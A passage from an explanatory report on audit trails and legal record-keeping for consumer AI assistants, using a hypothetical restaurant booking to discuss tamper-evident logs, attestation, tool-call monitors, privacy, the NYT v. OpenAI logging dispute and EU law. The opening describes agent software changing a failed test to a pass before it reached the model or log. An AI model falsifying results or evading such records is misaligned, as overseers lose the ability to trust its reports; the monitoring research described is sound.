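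Recording only the model's messages isn't enough, because the agent's software can falsify information before the model receives it. In 11 runs, the researchers' software changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log, so the recorded messages contained the false result. A second recorder had stored the failure code from the test program, which revealed the change in every run.

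*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system for large computing clusters that puts the recorder in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and sends the evidence to a central tamper-evident ledger. A program has to go through the kernel to read a file, so the recorder can log the read even if the program doesn't report it. But a kernel recorder on the platform's servers would still miss the deposit, and the booking company's administrators could presumably switch off a recorder on their own servers.

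Attested hardware could make that harder to hide. A chip with a built-in key signs a hash of the software a server has loaded, and outsiders compare it with the hash of a published program. iPhones do this before sending a request to Apple's Private Cloud Compute. If the published program always writes a log entry before it charges a card, a customer could confirm that the server was running that program. The customer would still have to trust the chip's maker and whoever reviewed the program for mistakes.

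Attestation also covers only the servers that take part. The booking company could charge cards from a different server running different software, unless its payments company accepted charges only from the attested server.

### What the protection costs

The cryptography takes very little time. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) measured 0.023 milliseconds to sign a message and 0.067 milliseconds to check a signature. Saving records safely to disk takes longer. *Governed MCP* estimated about one millisecond per write and left these writes out of its design for that reason.

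In Shaw's tests, saving the decision took about 45% of the server's time per decision when the service wasn't busy. One customer's chain could handle a median of only 58.5 decisions a second on a laptop, because each entry has to wait for the one before it. A platform with millions of users would therefore need many separate chains. It could give each user one, which would probably be fast enough, since a household is unlikely to need 58 tool calls a second.

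In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) measured a more complete system, unrelated to the cluster recorder of the same name. Their system intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run, scans the inputs for signs of an attack, and allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It signs each record and adds it to a hash chain, which gives it the top grade for integrity.

Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds extra. These figures include the scanning, the policy checks and the trip to the Aegis server. The server was local, so one in a distant data centre would take longer to respond, but a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to answer anyway.

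Aegis also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries with an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack. At that rate, an assistant making 20 calls a day would raise a false alarm about every four days, although booking tables and sending messages may involve fewer such queries.

For the restaurant request, Aegis could give the platform a signed record of the booking call, its inputs and the reply. Nian and colleagues, some of whom built Aegis, acknowledge that Aegis only partly captures responsibility. It records which component made the call and in which session, but not the full chain of delegation behind the call. It also doesn't cover calls that bypass its software, so it wouldn't record the app's charge to the saved card.

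halo-record is simpler and doesn't block anything. A developer adds one line of code around an agent, and the package records its tool calls, and can also record model calls, data access and approvals. It stores a hash and a redacted summary of each input in place of the original. If the summary omitted the deposit setting, an investigator who knew the rest of the booking call could hash one version with "accept deposit" set to yes and another with no, then see which matched.

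Zorz (2026) reported in *Halo-record* in August that the tool's early users were mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. Its developer, Brian Kuan, intends to fund the project by running a witness service. Small companies could lodge their hashes there, but the witness's income might then depend on the companies whose logs it is supposed to check.

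## Privacy, access and the risk that records are used in court

A record that nobody can alter can still do harm if the wrong person reads it. One month of a complete trail might contain a clinic appointment, the clinic's address, a pharmacy payment and a message asking a friend for a lift home. The clinic, the bank and the phone each hold some of this information already, and trace identifiers would link it. An investigator could use those identifiers to trace a deposit, but a thief, an employer or a jealous partner could also use them to reconstruct what the user did.

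The trail also includes data about people who never used the assistant. The platform's lookup at event 8 of the restaurant request contains both Sams' phone numbers, although neither Sam consented. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* gives a similar hypothetical example in which a woman named Layla asks her assistant to book a tapas restaurant, invite her book club and warn her if anyone's journey would take more than an hour. To estimate the journey times, the assistant must know roughly where every member is coming from, and a full record would keep those locations.

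### The case against recording everything

Privacy International wants assistants to process data on the user's device as far as possible, and to use it only for specific purposes the user has accepted. Once data reaches a company's servers, people find it very hard to learn where it goes next. Amazon, for example, processes all Alexa+ requests on its servers and used to employ people to listen to Alexa recordings. A company can also change its policy after collecting the data.

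Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, who argues that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data or keep it longer than it needed.

The main reply is that users need to see what happens to their data in order to contest it. Huynh and colleagues cite research in which people first ask who receives their data, then what those companies receive, and then how they use it. An audit trail could answer such questions, and the answers might lead someone to withdraw an app's permission. Other research they cite suggests that uncertainty often worries people more than any particular disclosure does. But Huynh and colleagues doubt that users would let the big assistant companies collect the data for a trail, because trust in those companies is low.

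The reply is fairly strong because companies already keep much of this data for their own purposes. Refusing to build an audit trail wouldn't delete those logs, and the user still couldn't read them. Privacy International asks for "visibility over all operations" and the ability to audit what companies do with personal data. These demands are compatible with its objection to collection if the user, not the company, holds the full record.

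### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The best-known fight over assistant logs arose from a copyright lawsuit, not a user's complaint. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying millions of the newspaper's articles to train its models. The newspaper also alleged that ChatGPT reproduced its articles in answers, which made other people's conversations with ChatGPT potential evidence.

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting logs of its models' output and to store separately any logs it would normally have deleted. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that the order covered chats users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws entitled people to erase. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days.

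According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to ordinary API customers. It didn't apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It also didn't affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts and answers.

District Judge Sidney Stein refused OpenAI's request to narrow the order on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

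The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to save new logs as of September 26, 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue saving logs from accounts linked to website domains that the newspapers had identified.

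By then, the plaintiffs had also asked for a sample of 120 million of the conversations, and OpenAI had offered 20 million with identifying details removed. The plaintiffs accepted the smaller sample but reserved the right to ask for more. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026.

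Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) sets out Stein's reasons. He thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the material protected users well enough. OpenAI had relied on a case about secret wiretaps, which he considered different because ChatGPT's users had given the company their conversations voluntarily. He found no rule requiring the court to choose the least burdensome method. He also reasoned that even conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles could matter, because OpenAI might use them to argue that its copying was fair use.

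Removing identifying details caused another dispute. The Times and the other publishers in the case said in a later filing (News Plaintiffs, 2026) that OpenAI first produced the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January.

On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these as anonymous and recently discovered. *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) adds that they dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles.

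In July, the News Plaintiffs asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They allege that it continued to delete logs after the May 2025 order, and that it had to replace more than a million conversations in the 20 million sample because the originals were gone. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it couldn't search its logs for their articles when it already had tools to do so. They want the judge to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

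On November 2, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could settle the fair use question without a trial. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* lists rulings made after the March order, including one in August that dismissed some of the claims. It lists no decision on sanctions, but OpenAI chooses which rulings to include.

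### What companies learned about keeping records

A court can demand whatever a company has stored, even for a dispute that doesn't involve the users. OpenAI could not hand over data it had never stored. A company that wants to avoid such demands therefore has a good reason to store as little as possible, which hurts anyone who later needs an audit trail.

Deleting logs once a lawsuit has begun is much riskier, as the sanctions motion shows. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build controls that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products, because a company that can only pause it for everyone has to choose between destroying possible evidence and keeping every user's deleted chats. They also suggest tracking the cost and privacy effects of saving the data so the company can negotiate an end date.

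A searchable trail would make it harder to argue that finding records is too expensive. In May 2025, OpenAI told the court that searching its logs for particular content would require a costly custom system. A platform that files every event under a trace identifier would struggle to claim that it can't find one customer's requests. It could also retrieve them without exposing other customers' requests, so a court might accept a smaller disclosure.

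That might not be enough, though. Data Privacy and Security Insider points out that if one side runs the search, the other can't check whether the results are complete. The user would have the same problem if the booking company searched its own log and sent them a single entry about the deposit.

### Deletion as a selling point

Companies also promote deletion to customers. Before iOS 27 came out, The Next Web's *Apple’s Siri app in iOS 27 will auto-delete your chats* reported that users would be able to keep Siri conversations for 30 days, a year or indefinitely. It described the timer as a way for Apple to distinguish itself from competitors whose users have to turn on temporary chats.

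Suppose a user with the 30-day setting made the restaurant request on October 20. Siri's copy would be deleted on November 19, 15 days before the user complained on December 4. The booking company would presumably still have its payment record, so only the user would lose evidence. Apple could reduce this problem by warning users before it deletes a conversation in which Siri spent money or contacted someone.

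### What GDPR allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, helps people investigate an assistant but also limits the records companies can keep for them to examine.

Article 15 lets people ask a company for a copy of their personal data and for details of why it uses the data, who has received it and how long it plans to keep it. The company normally has a month to answer. An EU user could send requests to all four companies in the restaurant example and might learn that the booking company had passed their phone number to a reservation service. Each Sam could also make a request, but the companies would have to protect other people's rights when they answered, so the wrong Sam shouldn't receive the user's calendar along with his own details.

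GDPR's minimisation rule limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. A related rule limits how long a company may keep that data in identifiable form, but doesn't set a number of days. A booking company could easily justify keeping the wording of an approval for as long as customers might dispute the charge. An assistant platform would find it harder to justify keeping every screenshot for years in case one became useful.

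The right to erasure in Article 17 of GDPR doesn't cover data that a company needs for legal claims or that EU or national law requires it to keep. A US court order isn't such a law, which is partly why the New York order was awkward for OpenAI until the October agreement released most of the European logs from it. Article 18 could help the user with the deposit. It lets people require a company to keep data it would otherwise delete if they need the data for a legal claim, but the user would have to ask before the company deletes it.

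### If the message is gone but its hash remains

Companies could hold less data if the content stayed with the user and everyone else received only its hash. Suppose at event 10 the phone sends "Dinner's booked for Friday at 7" to the wrong Sam. The device maker keeps the time, the trace identifier and the hash, but not the text. The user then deletes the message.

| Who still has the text | What an investigator can prove |
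|---|---|
| The wrong Sam | Whether his copy is exactly what the phone sent |
| Nobody, but the user remembers it | Whether the remembered wording is exactly right |
| Nobody, and no one remembers it | That the phone logged a message at that time, but not what it contained |

If the wrong Sam's copy of the message also contained the user's home address, a matching hash would confirm that the assistant had disclosed it. The hashes wouldn't match if he had added the address himself. But an innocent difference, such as his phone changing the straight apostrophe in "Dinner's" to a curly one, would also prevent a match, so the companies would have to agree on exactly what to hash.

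The hash of the text doesn't identify the recipient. The device maker could also store a hash of the phone number, but that would barely hide the number. There are at most 10 billion ten-digit numbers, and a computer that tested a billion a second could try them all in ten seconds.

The usual remedy is to add a long random value to the number or the text before hashing it, and to let only the user keep that value. Outsiders can then no longer guess the contents. But if the user loses the random value or refuses to supply it, nobody can check the wrong Sam's copy, so a user who is at fault can easily make the evidence useless.

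Even with a perfect match, the investigator would need the prompt from event 9 to explain why the model chose the wrong Sam. If the platform had kept only the prompt's hash, the investigator would need a copy the user had saved.

### Other ways to limit access

Encryption with separate keys lets companies store content they can't read. The booking call could have one key and the message to Sam another, so the user could open the first for an investigator without revealing the second. Destroying a key also erases the content in practice and leaves any hash chain intact. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) announced plans to encrypt ChatGPT messages on the user's device so that even OpenAI couldn't read them. With that design, a user who lost the key would also lose the evidence, and one who opened only favourable entries could mislead the investigator.

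Huynh and colleagues suggest making records less precise, such as by replacing an exact location with a general area or rounding times to the nearest half-hour. This would conceal much of someone's routine. But the platform's two booking calls, at 18:01:44 and 18:02:00, would both be recorded as 18:00, and so would the deposit. The parent links would still show the order of events, but an investigator could no longer use the times to match entries from an app that had dropped the identifier. It would be better to round the times in spoken answers and keep the exact times in a protected copy.

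Tiered retention means keeping less sensitive fields for longer. A platform might keep prompts for 90 days and the trace identifier, amount and approval status for two years. After a year, an investigator could still establish that the platform had no approval for a deposit, but not whether the model had received both Sams.

The tiers can also differ in who may read them. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular API customers for particular models. One option in that case is to keep their content in encrypted logs that no person reviews unless the law requires it. This protects customers from curious staff, but it probably also prevents staff from opening a log to settle a small complaint, though a court could still order them to open one.

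A stricter rule would keep the whole trail sealed until someone reported an incident, but that would make patterns hard to see. If the booking company took unapproved deposits from 500 people and three complained, an examiner who could open only those three records might think they were isolated mistakes. Software could count the unapproved charges across the sealed records and report only the total.

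These systems also have to check who is asking. Otherwise, a guest could ask a kitchen speaker where its owner went last Friday. Huynh and colleagues propose recognising the owner's voice or sending a prompt to the owner's phone. The prompt is safer for a detailed history, although it wouldn't stop a partner who knows the passcode. Stronger checks could also exclude people with a legitimate reason to ask, such as the wrong Sam, who is in the records but has no account with the platform.

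### Trade secrets

A company may refuse access to its records to protect itself as well as its users. Disclosing the platform's instructions to the model could help competitors, and disclosing the booking company's fraud rules could help criminals. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full reasoning text of its first reasoning model.

Such claims often cover only part of a record. The prompt at event 9 contains the platform's instructions and the user's own contacts, and only the instructions could be the platform's secret. The platform could black them out and still show whether the model had received both Sams. According to GDPR's introductory text, trade secrets may limit what a company discloses but shouldn't lead it to refuse everything.

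In a 2025 case involving the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company that claims information is secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. The case arose after a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check.

US courts often restrict who can see a secret document instead of excluding it from the case. The public copy of the News Plaintiffs' sanctions motion, for example, blacks out much of the testimony about what OpenAI could search, but the judge can read that testimony.

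Few people would go to court over a $40 deposit or a misdirected message. In such cases, the platform could let an independent examiner read its instructions to the model and report only whether they required the model to ask the user when two contacts matched.

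## What the law requires companies to record and disclose

An independent examiner can read only the records a platform has kept, and the law rarely requires a platform to keep any for an ordinary consumer assistant. The logging rules in the European Union's AI Act apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

### The AI Act's logging rules

The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. If a bank buys software that assesses loan applicants, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

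Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Providers must keep those logs for at least six months under Article 19 (activeMind.legal), and deployers must do the same under Article 26(6) (BAUER GROUP, *Record-Keeping*).

Each company has to keep only the logs under its own control. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, so it can be longer than six months. Other laws, particularly data protection laws, can change the period. Flux Point Studios, which sells record-keeping technology, points out that an AI system often outlives a customer's contract with its supplier. A bank that relied on its supplier's logs could lose access to them when it changed suppliers.

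Article 12 requires logs that help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use. The Act sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. BAUER GROUP's draft guide wrongly presents nearly the same list as the minimum for all high-risk systems.

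A company could therefore log a lot and still leave out approvals. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors aren't enough to comply when people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from confusion over who delegated what, or from someone not checking the result when they were supposed to. This is an interpretation of Article 12, not a ruling, but it fits the restaurant request, where the main dispute is whether anyone approved the deposit.

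Regulators, but not the public, can demand logs from a provider. However, a person seriously affected by a decision based on most kinds of high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision.

### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that the AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, moved their start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Such systems include those used in employment, education and credit assessment. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the duties start on August 2, 2028. The Act's general start date stayed at August 2, 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

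Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the delay was to give companies the supporting standards before the duties began. Two of these standards cover logging:

- ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes it as a set of common requirements for logging events in AI systems, with an information model to support them.
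- EN 18229-1 is a European standard written with the AI Act in mind. VDE, a German engineering association, lists its topics, which include how to choose the events to log and what deployers need for monitoring. It refers to ISO/IEC 24970.

If the EU formally adopts EN 18229-1 as a harmonised standard, regulators will presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. But in June 2026, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that EN 18229-1 was still out for comment and that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had only reached its final draft. *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (iTeh Standards) gives June 14, 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. If that date holds, companies will have less than six months to apply that edition before the first deadline.

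Both standards tie logging to a company's own risk management, so two companies could follow the same standard and record different events. For example, a company that had never considered unapproved charges a risk might well have no log field for approvals.

### Does the restaurant request count as high-risk?

A phone assistant that books restaurant tables and messages friends is almost certainly not high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, school admissions, credit checks and law enforcement, but neither of these tasks. An AI system can also count as high-risk through product safety laws. One of those laws covers phones, but an assistant that books tables isn't a safety component of the phone.

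The same assistant could become high-risk if an employer used it to filter job applications, which is a use on the list. The employer would then be a deployer and would have to keep its own logs. A person using an assistant at home is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional activity. This exclusion is sensible, since few people could run a compliant logging system, but it means that a household assistant has no deployer.

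If the restaurant request were high-risk, the six-month rule would require the platform to keep its logs from October 20 until at least April 20, so it would still have the prompts when the user complained on day 45. The platform's logs would probably still not cover the deposit, because the booking company's payment software may not be an AI system and the platform doesn't control that software's logs. But the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make written agreements with most of their component suppliers about the information the providers need, which would give the platform a way to ask for more.

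The law requires much less for assistants that aren't high-risk. Chatbots, for example, must disclose that users are dealing with AI, according to the law firm CMS. Companies that make general-purpose models must document how they built and tested them, and those with the most capable models must also track and report serious incidents. These rules don't require a model vendor to keep the answer in which its model picked the wrong Sam.

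European payment law is more useful for the deposit. If a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank or other payment provider must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. A record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer agreed. But this duty falls on the payment provider, not on any of the four companies that supply the assistant.

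### What the Product Liability Directive adds

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, and makes it risky for a company to withhold evidence once someone has sued. It doesn't require companies to keep logs.

The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. The new rules will cover a phone that its maker first supplies in 2027, even if the design is older. It is less clear whether they cover a cloud assistant that launched in September, although a substantial update can count as a new product.

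A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Even then, the Directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work

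The original message to the wrong Sam caused none of these. He learned about a dinner, and perhaps the user was embarrassed. Under the Directive's introductory text, a privacy infringement or a purely financial loss doesn't by itself create liability, so the $40 deposit isn't covered either. The user might have a claim over the message under GDPR, and over the deposit under contract or payment law.

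A different message could lead to a valid claim. Suppose a user with asthma tells the assistant, "Ask Sam to bring my inhaler." The message goes to a former colleague named Sam, nobody comes, and the user ends up in hospital. A claim against the platform would go roughly like this:

1. The user presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the message on the phone and the hospital's notes.
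2. The court can order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, such as its contacts lookup and the model's prompt. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets.
3. If the platform fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the assistant was defective.
4. The user still has to prove the injury and show that the defect caused it. The court presumes the causal link if the injury is typical of that kind of defect.
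5. The platform can try to disprove either presumption.

The user doesn't have to show that the platform hid anything on purpose. The court can also require the platform to present the evidence in a form that people can easily understand, so handing over millions of unsorted log entries would probably not be enough. It can even require the platform to compile a new document from its data.

### If the platform never kept the evidence

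The duty to disclose covers evidence that the defendant has "at its disposal". If the platform routinely deletes prompts after 30 days and the user sues on day 45, the platform may have nothing to hand over. It could argue that it hasn't failed to disclose anything, so the presumption shouldn't apply. The Directive doesn't clearly settle this, and national courts may reach different conclusions.

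The user has two other options. First, a court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the user shows that they are at least likely but would find them excessively difficult to prove, for example because the technology is complex. According to the introductory text, AI is one such technology, and a claimant shouldn't have to explain how the system works inside. This could help the user with the inhaler, but the user would still need some evidence that the assistant was to blame and not a mistake in the address book.

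The second option links the Directive to the AI Act. Courts presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. According to the introductory text, this includes products without a legally required logging function. A high-risk system could therefore be presumed defective for lacking logs, but an ordinary assistant could not, because no law requires it to have them.

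People also have much longer to sue than companies have to keep logs. A claimant normally has three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to sue usually expires ten years after the company placed the product on the market. Even a log kept for the six months the AI Act requires could be deleted long before a claim arrives.

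### How several companies share the liability

The platform would be the manufacturer of the assistant. The model vendor, as a component manufacturer, could also be liable if the platform built the model into the assistant and a defect in the model made the assistant defective. The device maker and the app developer could be liable if their own products were defective and contributed to the harm.

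If more than one company is liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them. Suppose a court awards the user with asthma €10,000 and finds both the platform and the model vendor liable. The user can collect all of it from the platform, which can then ask the vendor to contribute under national law. To get that contribution, the platform would want to show that it sent both Sams to the model and that the model chose badly. If the platform had deleted its prompts, it might have to bear the whole cost.

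Under an exception for small software companies, a company that supplies a component can agree in its contract with the manufacturer that the manufacturer won't seek reimbursement if the component proves defective. The injured person can still claim compensation from the small company.

The Directive bars companies from using their terms of service to escape liability to an injured person. In the UK, which is outside the EU, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm.

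Suing several companies together also helps a user get their records, because the Directive's disclosure rule applies to defendants. A user who sues only the platform would have to rely on other national rules to get the model vendor's records. The European think tank interface expects the Directive and US tort law to apply to AI agents, but warns that it can be hard to hold anyone accountable for harm that neither the developer nor the user intended or could reasonably have foreseen. Full records could at least show which company had the information that would have made the harm foreseeable.

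### The United States, Singapore and Australia

None of these countries has a general rule that consumer assistants must keep audit trails. The nearest rules and proposals are:

| Rule or proposal | Who has to record | For how long | Who may see the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation E, on debit card and other electronic payments | Banks and other firms that provide the account or card | Two years | Regulators; customers can get the documents behind a rejected complaint |
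| California's rules on automated decisions in employment | Employers | Four years | The state's civil rights agency, when it investigates |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Nobody, because it is voluntary | No legal minimum | No new right of access |
| Australian parliamentary committee's Recommendation 22 | Nobody yet | No period proposed | No new right of access |

Regulation E could help an American user whose deposit was charged to a debit card. The user has 60 days from when the bank sends the statement to report an error, so a complaint on day 45 would be in time. The bank must investigate, and if it rejects the complaint, the user can ask for copies of the documents it relied on, which might include those the booking company sent to justify the charge. Credit cards have similar rules.

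The bank could still reject the claim. Regulation E's definition of an unauthorised transfer generally excludes payments by someone to whom the customer gave the card or its details, unless the customer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. A bank might argue that saving a card in a booking app counts as giving the app those details. The law on payments by AI agents is too new for anyone to be confident how courts will treat this.

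A US company also has to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which is why OpenAI's deletions caused a dispute. But a platform that deletes its logs after 30 days under its normal policy usually breaks no rule if nobody has complained by then. When electronic records are lost, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. The EU Directive is tougher on a company that still has the evidence, because its presumption doesn't depend on intent.

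Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself in a California civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A platform could still argue that the booking company was at fault, and neither has to keep the records that would show who was.

In March 2026 the White House released a national policy framework for AI, and in May the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five allied agencies published guidance on AI agents. A policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, found that neither document fully resolved who is accountable for what agents do, according to Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*.

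Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access, to make named people responsible for it, and to monitor what it does after release. It also recommends giving agents identities traceable to a person or organisation. But the framework creates no new penalties, and a company can ignore its advice on logs without breaking the law.

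Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its final report on November 24, 2026. Under Recommendation 22, as Neely (2026) summarises it in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, the law must be able to hold a person or company accountable when an agent does something they would otherwise be responsible for. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* notes that none of the committee's 40-odd recommendations is law yet.

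Recommendation 22, as Neely describes it, concerns who is accountable for an agent and doesn't require anyone to keep records. Neely argues that companies should start keeping them anyway, before the first complaint. He cites a submission to the committee from the firm ValiDATA AI, which wants five things in place before an agent acts: identity, authority, constraints, evidence and recourse. The evidence would show what someone asked for, what the agent did, and on what basis.

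Neely thinks a chat log is enough for a low-stakes agent, such as one that books meetings, and that fuller records become necessary when an agent spends money, commits a business to something or advises a customer. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but a platform that kept fuller records only for payments would have missed the restaurant deposit, because the user had asked only for a table.

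In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review of cyber risks from AI. The review would have officials consider deadlines for reporting incidents in which AI agents misbehave, but it creates no new duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). An incident involving a $40 deposit would probably be too small for a national report anyway.

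### Which suppliers have no duty to record?

For an EU user making the restaurant request in December 2026, the duties of the four suppliers look like this:

| Supplier | What the law makes it keep | What that would show |
|---|---|---|
| Device maker | No log of the request | Nothing about events 1, 2 or 10 |
| Assistant platform | No log of the request | Nothing about events 3, 5 or 8 |
| Model vendor | Documents about the model, and incident records for the most capable models | How the vendor tested the model, but not its answers at events 4 and 9 |
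| App developer | Ordinary tax and accounting records | The amount and date of the deposit, but not whether anyone approved it |

GDPR doesn't change this much, because it requires companies to document the kinds of processing they do but not to log each request.

The device maker's obligations should change on December 11, 2027, when the main requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act take effect. Connected products will have to record security-relevant activity, including access to data, where the maker's risk assessment shows a need for it. This might produce a record of the calendar access at event 2. The requirement also covers software products, so it could apply to some of the assistant's own activity. But it is meant for detecting intrusions and sets no minimum retention period for the records, and products must let users opt out of the recording.

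For now, the device maker and the assistant platform have no legal duty to record any part of the restaurant request. The missing duty matters more for the platform, which has access to the most information about the request. It can lawfully delete its whole log the same evening unless a contract, a court order or a complaint requires it to keep the log.

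## What would lead each company to supply its records

A platform that can lawfully delete its log the same evening needs a reason other than the law to keep it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the company operating an agent pays for the logging, while the harm from missing logs falls on users and other people who had no say in the matter. The usual remedy is to make companies pay for the harm they cause, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that no liability rule can work without a record that lets someone divide responsibility for the harm. Without records, it is therefore hard to impose the liability that would give companies more reason to keep them.

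### Two firms and one missing record

Suppose an assistant's mistake does $100 of harm, and exactly one of two firms is at fault. There is a 20% chance it is the careful firm and an 80% chance it is the careless one. Keeping a record costs a firm $2. Either firm's record is enough to show which firm was at fault, and the firm at fault then pays the full $100. A firm can't hide a record it has kept, because a court could demand it.

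| | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost if it records | $2 + 20% of $100 = $22 | $2 + 80% of $100 = $82 |
| Cost if both are silent and each loses $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Cost if both are silent and they split the $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Expected cost if it is silent but the other firm records | $20 | $80 |

If withholding records costs each firm $20, perhaps in refunds and lost customers, both firms withhold them. Even the careful firm saves $2 by doing so, and the user bears the other $60.

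Now suppose that silent firms have to split the full $100. The careful firm records, because its expected cost is $22 if it does and $50 if it doesn't. The careless firm still doesn't record, because the careful firm's record will show who was at fault anyway, and keeping its own would raise its expected cost from $80 to $82. But the user now gets the full $100 from whichever firm was at fault.

A rule like this only has to make silence expensive for the firm least likely to be at fault. In this example, any cost above $22 would be enough. An even split can still fail. If each firm had a 50% chance of being at fault, recording would cost $52 and silence $50, so both would stay silent. If four firms split the bill evenly, silence would cost each of them $25, and a firm would record only if its chance of being at fault was below 23%. To cover most of these cases, the rule could charge silent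 firms somewhat more than the harm.

This result also depends on the assumption that a firm cannot hide records that hurt it. If the careful firm could show its record only when it helped, it would keep one even under the first rule, at an expected cost of $6. A power to demand records, without a duty to keep them, can therefore lead companies to keep fewer. AI companies learned much the same from the New York Times order.

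The example also depends on one firm's record being enough to settle fault, and often it isn't. In the restaurant request, the platform could prove that its booking call refused deposits, but the user might still have accepted one on the booking app's own screen. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how several parties, each holding part of the trace, could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding all of it. A simpler rule would make each company answer for its own events. A booking company with no record of approval for a charge would have to refund it, whatever records the platform had kept.

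### What each supplier gains and risks

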